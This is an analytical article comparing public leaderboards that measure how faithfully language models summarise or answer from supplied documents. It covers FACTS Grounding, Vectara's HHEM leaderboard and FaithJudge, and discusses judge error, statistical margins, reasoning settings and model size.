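Vectara's leaderboard tests only summarising and uses a single checker. FACTS Grounding covers more kinds of document tasks and uses general language models as judges. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it in December 2024 on Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns. Its score is the share of responses that stay within the supplied document and do what the user asked, so higher is better.

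*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,719 prompts, 860 public and 859 private. Each contains a document from the web, a request, and an instruction to rely on the document alone. People wrote all the requests, which are to answer questions, summarise or rewrite. One asks for a summary of pregnancy outcomes in a hospital study, and another asks what a US appeals court concluded about medical marijuana. Because the score covers all these tasks, it doesn't measure the faithfulness of summaries alone.

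The documents can be up to 32,000 tokens long, but they average 2,500 tokens, or roughly 1,900 words. The writers also avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can combine figures from a long annual report when summarising it.

### How the judges score a response

A judge passes a response only if the prompt supports every claim in it. Sentences that make no factual claim, such as "Enjoy your fruit!" in an example from one of the judging prompts, need no support. Under that judging prompt, the judge may use only trivial outside knowledge, so the test is close to the source-only rule.

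In version 1 of FACTS Grounding, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every response, and a model's score was the average of the three pass rates. Jacovi and colleagues used three judges to limit self-preference, because they found that models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Some of that gap may reflect differences in quality, and each judge scored at least one of Google's smaller Flash models higher than itself. The judges differed much more in strictness. GPT-4o passed about 74% of its own responses, while Gemini 1.5 Pro passed about 87% of them.

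A model could do well on such a test by saying almost nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy a research report identifies. The response calls wind energy good "because it's renewable and clean" and adds that it has some challenges. The report supports all of this, but the response leaves out specifics a reader would want, such as costs, suitable locations and effects on wildlife. The judges therefore also fail any response that doesn't adequately address the request, even if it is fully grounded.

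In version 1, this second check lowered the nine tested models' scores by between 0.4 and 2.9 points. It also reversed the top two, leaving Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental first with 83.6%. The check probably catches only the worst cases. On 450 labelled responses, the three judges seem to have missed between 63% and 81% of the inadequate ones, and they all had to agree before a response was disqualified. If so, the panel caught at most about a fifth of them. (The published table doesn't define its error rates, but the opposite reading would have the judges rejecting most of the adequate responses.)

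### Version 2 and its scores

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2, which followed in December 2025. This version keeps the same prompts but replaces the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changes their instructions. Grounding also became one of four tests, alongside answering questions from memory, searching the web and interpreting images. The "FACTS Score" is the average of all four, so readers interested in summaries need the grounding column. The table gives both scores for 11 of the paper's 15 models.

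| Model | Grounding score (%) | 95% margin (points) | Four-part FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | ±2.0 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | ±2.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | ±2.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | ±2.1 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | ±3.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | ±2.3 | 45.9 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | ±2.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | ±2.3 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | ±2.3 | 50.5 |
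| o3 | 36.2 | ±2.2 | 52.0 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | ±3.0 | 37.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the highest four-part average but the fourth-highest grounding score, and o3 ranks fifth on the average but 14th on grounding. Press coverage has tended to lead with the average. For example, VentureBeat's *The 70 factuality ceiling* gets its title from the fact that no model's average reached 70, and its results table omits the grounding column. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already above 70 on grounding.

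The newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* reported that GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.2% as of 25 March 2026 (Doroshenko, 2026). This figure is second-hand and needs some caution, because the same issue gives the best four-part average as 67.7%, lower than Gemini 3 Pro's score three months earlier. Either Kaggle had recalculated the scores or the newsletter's data were incomplete. Several newer generations of models have come out since.

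Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, even though the prompts are the same. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which collects scores from the original benchmark, lists 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under version 2, Pro scores 74.2% and Flash scores 69.9%. The preview may have differed a little from the final model, but the drops of about 14 and 15 points are probably due to the new judging.

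### How the judges' mistakes affect the scores

Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges on 320 responses that people had labelled. Going by their published percentages, 252 (79%) were grounded and 68 were ungrounded. The table shows how many of each the two chosen judges passed, and how GPT-5 did with the old instructions.

| Judge | Grounded responses passed (of 252) | Ungrounded responses passed (of 68) | Share of all 320 passed |
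|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, old instructions | 234 | 49 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5, new instructions | 183 | 22 | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions | 210 | 35 | 76.6% |

A slight change in the wording of GPT-5's instructions lowered its pass rate on identical responses by 24 points, from well above the human figure of 79% to well below it. With the new instructions, GPT-5 caught many more ungrounded responses but also rejected 69 of the 252 grounded ones. Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on grounded and ungrounded responses. GPT-5's macro-F1 rose only from 61.8 to 65.2.

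These errors put a ceiling on the score. GPT-5 passed 72.6% of grounded responses and Gemini 2.5 Flash 83.3%, so if those rates held everywhere, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score

(72.6 + 83.3) / 2 ≈ 78%.

Because the estimate uses only 252 grounded responses, the ceiling could be four or five points higher or lower. GPT-5.2's 76.2% might therefore be close to the maximum, and it does not mean that about a quarter of the model's responses contain unsupported claims.

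The judges also passed 32.4% and 51.5% of ungrounded responses, so by the same arithmetic a model whose responses were never fully grounded would still score about 42%. Scores would therefore range only from 42% to 78%, and the 5.2-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro would correspond to a true gap of about 14 points.

But o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%, both below this floor, so the judges' error rates can't be the same for every model. This is probably because a response with five unsupported claims is easier to catch than a response with one. Disqualified responses could also pull a score below the floor. The ceiling may vary too, since a long grounded response gives a judge more sentences to reject by mistake. The calculation is a good reason not to treat a grounding score as the true share of grounded responses, but it can't correct any one model's score.

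Google has a stake in the results, because it runs the benchmark and makes several of the leading models. The two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each supply half of the verdicts and also rank second and third. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* recommends treating the rankings with caution for this reason, but credits Google with documenting its methods and keeping part of the test private. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announcement, Kaggle holds the private prompts and runs the tests, though Google owns Kaggle.

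The scores don't follow a simple pattern of judges favouring their own developers' models. The top four models come from Google and OpenAI, which also made the judges, but so do the bottom two, o3 and o4-mini. Jacovi and colleagues published each judge's scores for version 1, but the version 2 paper gives only averages. Separate scores would show whether Gemini 2.5 Flash rates Google's models higher than GPT-5 does.

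### Other leaderboards that supply documents

FaithJudge, the method that shows its judge how people labelled similar responses, also has a public leaderboard. Each model receives 511 tasks. Fewer than half involve summarizing articles from FaithBench and RAGTruth, and the rest involve answering questions from supplied passages or turning structured data into prose. The judge is o3-mini, and the leaderboard reports the share of responses it flags as unfaithful, so a lower score is better.

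Galileo, a company that sells software for testing AI systems, published a Hallucination Index in 2023 and again in 2024. The second edition tested 22 models, which are now old, by asking them questions about texts of between about 1,000 and 100,000 tokens. Galileo had a language model judge several times whether the text supported each response, and used the share of "yes" verdicts as the score, so four out of five gave 0.8. The index averages these scores, so a result of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of responses were free of errors.

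HalluHard, released in February 2026, is a borderline case because models have to find their own sources. It starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model adds two follow-up questions to each. The benchmark checks whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim attached to it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports an overall hallucination rate of about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the best result in the test, and about 60% without it.

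The second check is much like a test of faithfulness, and it was harder to pass. On the research questions, web search cut Claude's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of failed content checks from 83.9% to 29.5%. Evidently, the model still misreported some of the real sources it found. These rates can't substitute for summary error rates, because a model summarising a document it has been given doesn't have to search for or choose its sources.

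### Tests of recalled knowledge

Press reports often give a "hallucination rate" from a test that has no source document. One such test, AA-Omniscience, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions that models must answer from memory. It measures how much a model can recall and how often it makes up an answer instead of declining to answer, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. In March 2026, Grok 4.20 set a record by avoiding made-up answers 78% of the time.

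That percentage covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, declines to answer 30 and gets 10 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, although it got only 10% of all the questions wrong. A model can lower this rate by declining more often, even if it answers no more questions correctly.

The resulting figures can make a model look far better or far worse at summarising than it is. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a November result from AA-Omniscience, but the headline doesn't mention that models answer the test's questions from memory. A reader might assume that the model makes errors in about 4% of its summaries. In the other direction, The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* calls AA-Omniscience "a similar benchmark"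 and gives Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate on it as 88%, which means the model nearly always guessed when it didn't know an answer. With a document in the prompt, the same model had 69.0% of its responses accepted on FACTS Grounding, and HHEM flagged 13.6% of its summaries.

In the FACTS results, recall and grounding are only loosely related. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on grounding but only 30.7% on questions answered from memory, while o3 scored 36.2% on grounding and 57.1% from memory. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.28, which is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on recall but five points lower on grounding.

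## Why do public leaderboards rank the same models differently?

A model near the top of one leaderboard can rank much lower on another. The table compares models' scores on FACTS Grounding version 2, where higher is better, with the share of their summaries that HHEM flagged on Vectara's old and new sets of articles, where lower is better. The grounding scores come from Cheng and colleagues, the old-article rates from Vectara's August 2025 leaderboard, and the new-article rates from Vectara's November 2025 launch announcement. A dash means the source gives no figure.

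| Model | FACTS Grounding v2 (%) | Vectara, old articles (% flagged) | Vectara, new articles (% flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 2.6 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 1.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 1.4 | above 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | – | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8 | – | above 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 3.2 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.1 | 4.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.8 | 4.2 | – |
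| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 4.8 | above 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 2.0 | – |
| o3 | 36.2 | 6.8 | – |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 4.6 | – |

The old-article rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash are for preview versions, and GPT-5's is for its high reasoning setting.

On the new articles, Vectara's ranking seems to have little in common with Google's. Gemini 3 Pro has the fourth-highest score of 15 models on Google's FACTS Grounding, but it was not among the 25 best models on Vectara's list at launch. Provisional rates for eight models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) give a rank correlation of about −0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. GPT-4.1 ranks first of the eight on Vectara's leaderboard and last on FACTS Grounding. The correlation is rough because Vectara's announcement gives an exact rate for only one of the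 eight, Gemini 3 Pro. With so few models, chance could produce any value between about −0.7 and 0.7. The result makes close agreement between the rankings unlikely, but it doesn't show that models good at one test tend to be bad at the other.

On Vectara's old articles, by contrast, the rank correlation with FACTS Grounding is about 0.70 across the ten models in the table that have rates on that set. GPT-4.1 is again the main exception, with the third-lowest rate but the eighth-highest grounding score.

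### How much of a ranking is chance

If a checker flags a share r of n summaries, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n).

This gives a margin of error of ±0.7 points for a rate of 10% on 7,700 articles, and ±0.75 points for a rate of 1.5% on 1,000. The margins are nearly equal, but the models on the old leaderboard were much closer together. In August 2025, 28 of them had rates between 0.8% and 2.2%.

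The margin of error for the gap between two models is wider than the margin for either model's rate. For models at 0.6% and 1.4% on 1,000 articles, it is about ±0.9 points, slightly more than the 0.8-point gap between them. The models in the top 14 places on the August leaderboard were therefore statistically tied with first place. On the new articles, two models with rates near 10% have to differ by almost a point before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Comparing the two models article by article could detect somewhat smaller gaps, because both summarize the same hard articles.

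TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* bases its headline on one such tie. It gives rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o, which correspond to 14 and 15 flagged summaries out of about 1,000.

The decimals in TechRadar's figures also suggest that Vectara used 1,006 articles, because o3-mini's rate of 0.795% equals 8 summaries out of 1,006. Vectara's page says that it computed the rates on only the 831 documents that every model had summarised, but 0.795% of 831 is 6.6, which is not a whole number of summaries. The note about 831 documents was probably left over from an earlier version.

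The models in second, third and fourth place on FACTS Grounding are also effectively tied, since their scores are within a point of each other and each has a margin of error of about two points. Chance can't explain GPT-4.1's position, however. It was statistically tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro on Vectara's old articles but is almost 29 points behind it on FACTS Grounding.

### What a different judge changes

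Version 2 of FACTS Grounding has the same prompts as version 1 but uses new judges with new instructions. Cheng and colleagues ran both sets of judges, each with its own instructions, on the same 320 responses. Their published accuracy figures imply that the three old judges passed 96%, 85% and 77% of the responses, or 86% on average, and the two new judges passed 77% and 64%, or 70% on average.

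The new judging lowered the pass rate for identical responses by about 16 points. That is enough to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash score about 14 and 15 points lower in version 2 than in the version 1 results on LLM Stats.

This comparison is much weaker evidence about the order of the models, which changes only if a judge is stricter with some models than with others. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Flash under both sets of judges, by 2.5 points in version 1 and 4.3 in version 2, but two models are too few to show whether the new judges reordered the rest.

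FaithBench offers better evidence about how models rank, because its human labels put ten models in order. Tamber and colleagues found that FaithJudge reversed the human order for 6 of the 45 pairs of models, compared with 16 for Vectara's HHEM leaderboard.

Qwen 2.5 7B shows how large the disagreement can be. In August 2025, HHEM flagged 2.8% of its summaries, the third-lowest rate among the ten models. FaithBench's annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 73% of its summaries, the highest share.

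The comparison favours FaithJudge because it assessed the same summaries that people had labelled, using human labels for similar summaries as a guide. The HHEM leaderboard used a larger and probably easier set of articles, and this difference may explain some of the ten extra reversals. But HHEM probably caused some of them too, since it did little better than guessing when it judged whole summaries from FaithBench.

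FaithJudge's leaderboard also differs from HHEM's. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for 12 models, and their rank correlation with Vectara's August HHEM rates is about 0.4. Much of the disagreement comes from one model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, without which the correlation rises to about 0.7. FaithJudge gives it the third-lowest rate of the 12 (9.8%), while HHEM gives it the highest (7.7%). R1-0528 wrote the longest summaries of the 12 on Vectara's articles, averaging 139 words, which may have given HHEM more to flag. But fewer than half of FaithJudge's tasks are summaries, so the model may instead have done better on the other tasks.

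OpenAI's o3-mini moved in the opposite direction, from the lowest HHEM rate of the 12 models (0.8%) to the sixth-lowest FaithJudge rate (12.5%). FaithJudge uses o3-mini as its judge, so a judge's bias towards its own writing can't explain the drop.

### What counts as an error

FaithBench's labels also allow the definition of an error to change while the summaries and annotators stay the same. Ranking the models by all hallucinations instead of only unwanted ones reverses the order of 7 of the 45 pairs. Changing the definition therefore reorders these models about as much as FaithJudge's mistakes do.

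Three of the seven reversals involve Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often added harmless background. The definition clearly matters for a model that does this, though some of the reversals might disappear in a sample larger than 75 summaries per model.

Vectara's prompt forbids outside knowledge, but one of the FACTS Grounding judging prompts allows it if it is trivial. A model that adds that Bergen is in Norway could therefore pass on FACTS Grounding and fail on Vectara's leaderboard. Neither Vectara nor Google reports how often models lose marks for true additions, so the effect on their rankings is unknown.

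### What different documents change

Vectara's switch from its old articles to new ones reversed the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In August 2025, Vectara listed GPT-5 at 1.4% and Flash-Lite at 2.9%, a gap slightly too large to be due to chance. That November, Flash-Lite led the new leaderboard at 3.3%, while GPT-5 was above 10%, reportedly at 15.1%. Flash-Lite's rate hardly changed, but GPT-5's rose at least sevenfold. The rate for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B also rose, from 2.4% to more than 10%.

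Something about the new test evidently affects some models much more than others, since a checker that had become equally stricter with every model would not have produced this pattern. The longer and more technical articles are the most obvious possible cause, because HHEM flags more summaries of long and complex articles within the new set, where the prompt and checker are the same. Vectara also found that the pattern across subjects varies by model, so a different mix of articles could change the ranking.

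But the prompt changed at the same time. The new prompt bans inference, which could lower the score of a model that tends to connect facts and draw conclusions, if HHEM marks those conclusions as unsupported. The new length limit may also matter, because models that write longer summaries within it make more statements that could be wrong.

The checker probably changed too, though it is unclear by how much. Vectara's August page lists the commercial HHEM-2.1 as the old checker, but Tamber and colleagues mention the free version. If the August page is correct, the switch to the current HHEM-2.3 was a smaller change than a switch from the free version would have been.

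### Settings and versions under one name

Many models let the user choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers, and a leaderboard entry may cover only one setting. Vectara's August leaderboard lists GPT-5 separately at two settings, tested with the same articles, prompt and checker. The checker, HHEM, flagged 1.4% of summaries at the high setting and 4.9% at the minimal one. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it puts the minimal entry about 80 places lower.

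Using Vectara's minimal-effort GPT-5 entry instead of its high-effort one lowers the correlation with FACTS Grounding across ten models from 0.70 to about 0.45. Cheng and colleagues label their Claude Sonnet 4.5 entry as a "thinking" version but don't state the reasoning effort they used for GPT-5, so readers can't tell from the published tables which of Vectara's two GPT-5 entries is the proper match.

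More reasoning did not always help on Vectara's articles. OpenAI's o4-mini had a hallucination rate of 6.8% at its low reasoning setting, 4.6% at the default and 5.1% at the high setting, and the last two rates are too close to tell which setting is better.

Developers also update models without changing the main name. The experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 had a rate of 1.1%, and the June preview had 2.6%. Matching FACTS Grounding's entry to the March version would raise the ten-model correlation from 0.70 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 3.9%, and its later 0324 release had 8.0%. A newer version isn't necessarily more faithful, so a score for one release is poor evidence about the next.

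### Refusals, length and the user's request

Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate, while FACTS Grounding would presumably fail them for not addressing the request. This difference can outweigh the hallucinations themselves. On Vectara's old articles, the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised only 91.2% of the documents, and HHEM flagged 1.3% of those summaries. If refusals had counted as failures, its failure rate would have been

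1 − 0.912 × 0.987 ≈ 10%.

Applying the same rule to all ten models moves Gemini 2.5 Flash from first place to last. It also lowers the correlation with FACTS Grounding from 0.70 to about 0.16, almost entirely because of Flash. How a leaderboard treats refusals can therefore change its order, but here the change makes the two rankings less alike. Flash probably refused few of Google's prompts, since it placed second on FACTS Grounding. The preview may have been more cautious than the final model, or Vectara's articles may have triggered its content filter more often.

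Most of the other models in the comparison almost never refused to summarize an article, so refusals can't explain their rankings. GPT-4.1, for example, summarized every one of Vectara's old articles.

The length a task requires is another possible cause. Both leaderboards fail a whole response for one unsupported claim, so the order of two models can depend on how much they have to write. Suppose model A makes an error in 1% of its claims and writes eight claims per summary, while model B makes an error in 0.5% and writes 30. If errors are independent, about 8% of A's summaries and 14% of B's contain an error, so A ranks higher. If a request needs a detailed answer and both models write 30 claims, A's failure rate rises to 26% while B's stays at 14%. B then ranks higher, even though neither model's error rate per claim has changed.

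FACTS Grounding asks for long responses and Vectara asks for concise summaries, so this mechanism would help models that are usually brief on Vectara's leaderboard. GPT-4.1 is one such model, averaging 72 words on the old articles, compared with 96 for GPT-5 at its high setting. But length isn't decisive. GPT-5 wrote shorter summaries at its minimal setting than at its high one, yet more of them were flagged, and o3 had the highest rate of flagged summaries among the ten models despite averaging 78 words.

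The requests also differ. Vectara uses one fixed instruction, while the requests on FACTS Grounding vary, and some are chatty or include formatting rules. One user mentions a sister's dog in New York before asking how window-cleaning robots work and what they mean for human window cleaners. A model could easily answer the second part with general remarks about automation that aren't in the supplied article. Another prompt requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each, but the question is only which famous economists the document mentions. A model that pads its answer to fill the bullet points may add unsupported statements.

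Such prompts could explain why a good summariser does badly on FACTS Grounding, but the published results don't show whether they do. Cheng and colleagues give one grounding score per model, without separate scores for summaries, questions and rewriting. They also don't report how many responses failed for unsupported claims and how many for not addressing the request. GPT-4.1 may have failed more than half of the prompts because it added unsupported claims, because it left too much out, or because the new judges marked down its style.

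### Which leaderboard to use

Vectara's new leaderboard, especially its breakdown by subject and complexity, is the closest match for someone who wants plain summaries of business documents. Score differences of less than a point are best ignored. The ranking is less useful to someone who would welcome true background information, because Vectara's prompt forbids models from adding it.

FACTS Grounding is more suitable for an assistant that answers varied requests about a supplied document. FaithJudge is the better guide for short news-like texts, if it lists the models being compared. Its ranking agreed best with human labels, but this was measured on short, difficult articles for which it already had labelled examples. Newer models have since replaced all 12 on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*.

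A model that does well under different judges and on different documents is a safer choice than one that leads a single leaderboard. Among the older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on FACTS Grounding and the second-lowest hallucination rate on FaithJudge's list, and HHEM flagged only 2.6% of its summaries of Vectara's old articles. In contrast, o3 was near the bottom on FACTS Grounding and had the highest hallucination rate of the ten models on those articles. When leaderboards disagree as sharply as they do about GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, users will learn more from a small test on their own documents, with the reasoning setting they intend to use, than from either ranking.

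## Are larger models and reasoning models more faithful summarisers?

Vectara's new leaderboard doesn't show that larger models write more faithful summaries, though they do better on most other tests. HHEM flagged 3.1% of the summaries by GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, and 13.6% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable models of late 2025. When the leaderboard launched, IBM's Granite 4 ranked close behind the leader, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and ahead of most frontier models.

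FACTS Grounding version 2, by contrast, suggests that larger models are more faithful. GPT-5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-5 mini, o3 seven points higher than o4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro four points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Model size

Among very small models, size clearly affects faithfulness. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared two of Meta's Llama models on news articles and chat dialogues. Depending on the dataset, 64% to 83% of the summaries by the 1-billion-parameter model were unfaithful, compared with 17% to 30% of those by the 8-billion-parameter model. In the unfaithful summaries of dialogues, 43% of the smaller model's tokens were hallucinated, compared with 23% of the larger model's. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025), the smallest Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion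 parameters, likewise had the worst HHEM scores in their family.

At larger sizes, the advantage shrinks or disappears. On FaithBench's difficult articles, Llama 3.1 70B had only four fewer summaries with unwanted hallucinations than Llama 3.1 8B, out of 75. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* gives rates that correspond to 32 flagged responses out of 511 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34 for the larger Pro. It also reports a higher rate for Qwen 2.5 72B (20.7%) than for Mistral Small (17.0%), which has 24 billion parameters.

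*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern in a system that answers questions from a scientific facility's records. The team tested ten language models and kept the rest of the system fixed. The share of essential facts in the answers varied by only 12 points, but the hallucination rate ranged from 5.6% to 30.6% and didn't follow parameter count. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model had the lowest rate, while some larger open models had rates above 23%. The models were answering questions rather than summarising, but both tasks involve writing from supplied text.

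The comparison between GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3 Pro is weak evidence about size, because the two models also differ in developer, training and style. Comparing models within one family is better. The claim-checking site Lenz quotes a March 2026 version of Vectara's leaderboard that has GPT-5.4 mini at 5.5%, which is 2.4 points worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano and a far larger gap than chance would explain. So a model doesn't need to be large to restate a text accurately. But summarising also involves choosing what to include, and a small model could get a low rate by leaving out whatever is hard to state correctly.

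Larger models do better than their smaller siblings on FACTS Grounding, possibly because the user's request determines what the response has to cover. The benchmark's scores don't show that newer models are generally more faithful, though. GPT-5.1, for example, scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 scored worse than DeepSeek-V3

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Several did badly on Vectara's leaderboards, most famously DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compared R1 with V3, the non-reasoning model it was built on, and also compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o. It checked the summaries with HHEM and with three pairs of model judges following the FACTS method, and the table shows the percentage that each flagged.

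| Checker | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09 | 1.99 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89 | 2.69 | 1.39 | 1.89 |

R1 scored worse than V3 with all four methods, by 10.4 points with HHEM but only 1.1 to 1.4 points with the three pairs of judges. On about 1,000 articles, gaps as small as the judges' could be due to chance, and the three results aren't independent because each judge belongs to two of the pairs. HHEM and the judges rank o1 and GPT-4o in opposite orders, but these differences are also too small to settle which model is better. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say that reasoning makes models less faithful.

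Its follow-up, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly. When V3 received R1's reasoning in its prompt, HHEM flagged 3.3% of its summaries, about the same as without that reasoning. When V3 was only told to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. R1's errors seem to arise when it writes the summary, because V3 should have picked up at least some of them if they arose in the reasoning.

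Vectara then took 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's, and had five people label both summaries.

| Model | Hallucinated (of 50) | Benign only | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

R1 had 27 more hallucinated summaries than V3, and harmless additions, which FaithBench calls benign, account for 26 of the 27. For example, R1 added that a television show was "South Korean" and that the film *Rio* was "animated", and it named COVID-19 where the article gave only case numbers and dates. Vectara calls this "overhelping". Ravichander and colleagues found a different weakness in the better models they tested, whose errors were mostly misreadings of the source. Under the outside-knowledge rule, R1 and V3 would have almost the same number of hallucinated summaries on these articles. The sample can't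 show how they compare on articles where HHEM gave both models the same verdict.

Some additions are inferences. One article described an arrest and plants in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 added that the police had found cannabis. Most readers would draw the same conclusion, but Vectara doesn't report how many additions were inferences like this one and how many came from background knowledge.

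False alarms by the checker, HHEM, explain little of R1's high hallucination rate, since the annotators also found hallucinations in nearly all of R1's 50 summaries. Vectara first suspected that R1 wrote many borderline summaries, because its HHEM scores were much more spread out than V3's, but the flagged summaries seem to have scored well below the cutoff of 0.5. R1's mean score was 0.82 and its median 0.91, so if the summaries that passed averaged about 0.91, the flagged ones averaged only about 0.28. HHEM's mistakes mattered more for V3. It had passed most of V3's summaries in this sample, and its published agreement with the annotators implies that it missed 12 to 15 of the 19 hallucinated ones. V3's true rate was therefore probably higher than 3.9%, which would narrow the gap between the two models.

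The model judges made the opposite mistake. With the FACTS prompt, they agreed with the annotators on 17% of R1's summaries and 67% of V3's. A judge that passed every summary would have agreed on 8% and 62%. The judges evidently passed most benign additions, which would explain why their ratings of the two models differed so little. Vectara presents this result as a reason to prefer HHEM, its own product, but that holds only for someone who wants true additions counted as errors.

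R1's problem also doesn't extend to every reasoning model. In Vectara's early figures, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview had a hallucination rate of 16.1%, compared with 3.0% for the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B. But the later Qwen3-32B, also a reasoning model, had a rate of 2.8%, and DeepSeek's update to R1, R1-0528, was down to 7.7% by August 2025. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't reliably produce high rates, which seem to depend on how a developer trains the reasoning model.

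### Turning reasoning up or down in one model

R1 and V3 differ in more than how much they reason, because they are different models. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, kept the prompt fixed and varied only GPT-5's reasoning setting, from minimal to high. They tested it on how-to articles, scientific papers and tables of results. As reasoning increased, its scores on two entailment checkers, SummaC and AlignScore, fell, but its summaries remained about as similar to human-written ones.

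They repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash at three reasoning budgets. Each cell gives the AlignScore result, then the SummaC result. Higher is better for both.

| Reasoning budget | News articles | Scientific papers | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.492 / 0.322 | 0.878 / 0.483 | 0.989 / 0.307 |
| 256 | 0.616 / 0.328 | 0.976 / 0.476 | 0.994 / 0.294 |
| 1,024 | 0.528 / 0.318 | 0.747 / 0.532 | 0.987 / 0.296 |

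Faithfulness does not steadily rise or fall as the budget grows. On scientific papers, the largest budget scores worst on AlignScore and best on SummaC, so the answer depends on the checker. Yuan and Zhang used 100 documents from each dataset and ran each configuration once, so some of the variation may be noise.

The GPT-5 result also conflicts with Vectara's August 2025 leaderboard, where HHEM flagged far fewer of GPT-5's summaries at the high reasoning setting than at the minimal one. The documents, prompts and checkers were all different, and any of these could explain the conflict. For example, a model that reasons more may combine facts from several places in one sentence, which SummaC can't confirm even when it is correct. Human labels for GPT-5's summaries at each setting would resolve this, but Yuan and Zhang's human ratings cover only one setting. At that setting, GPT-5 received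 an average faithfulness rating of 4.42 out of 5, higher than the four versions of GPT-4.1 with different prompts that people also rated. GPT-5 could still become less faithful when it reasons for longer.

*HalluWorld* (2026) suggests why results might vary with the task. It tests models on small constructed worlds whose true state is known, and compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with and without extended reasoning. When the answer was in the supplied text, reasoning lowered Sonnet's error rate from 2.8% to 1.1% and Opus's from 3.7% to 1.7%. When the question was about what would happen next, reasoning raised Sonnet's error rate from 19.7% to 24.0% and Opus's from 20.1% to 25.2%. These tasks are not summarising, but if the pattern carries over, reasoning should help a model report what a document says and hurt when the model works out causes and consequences.

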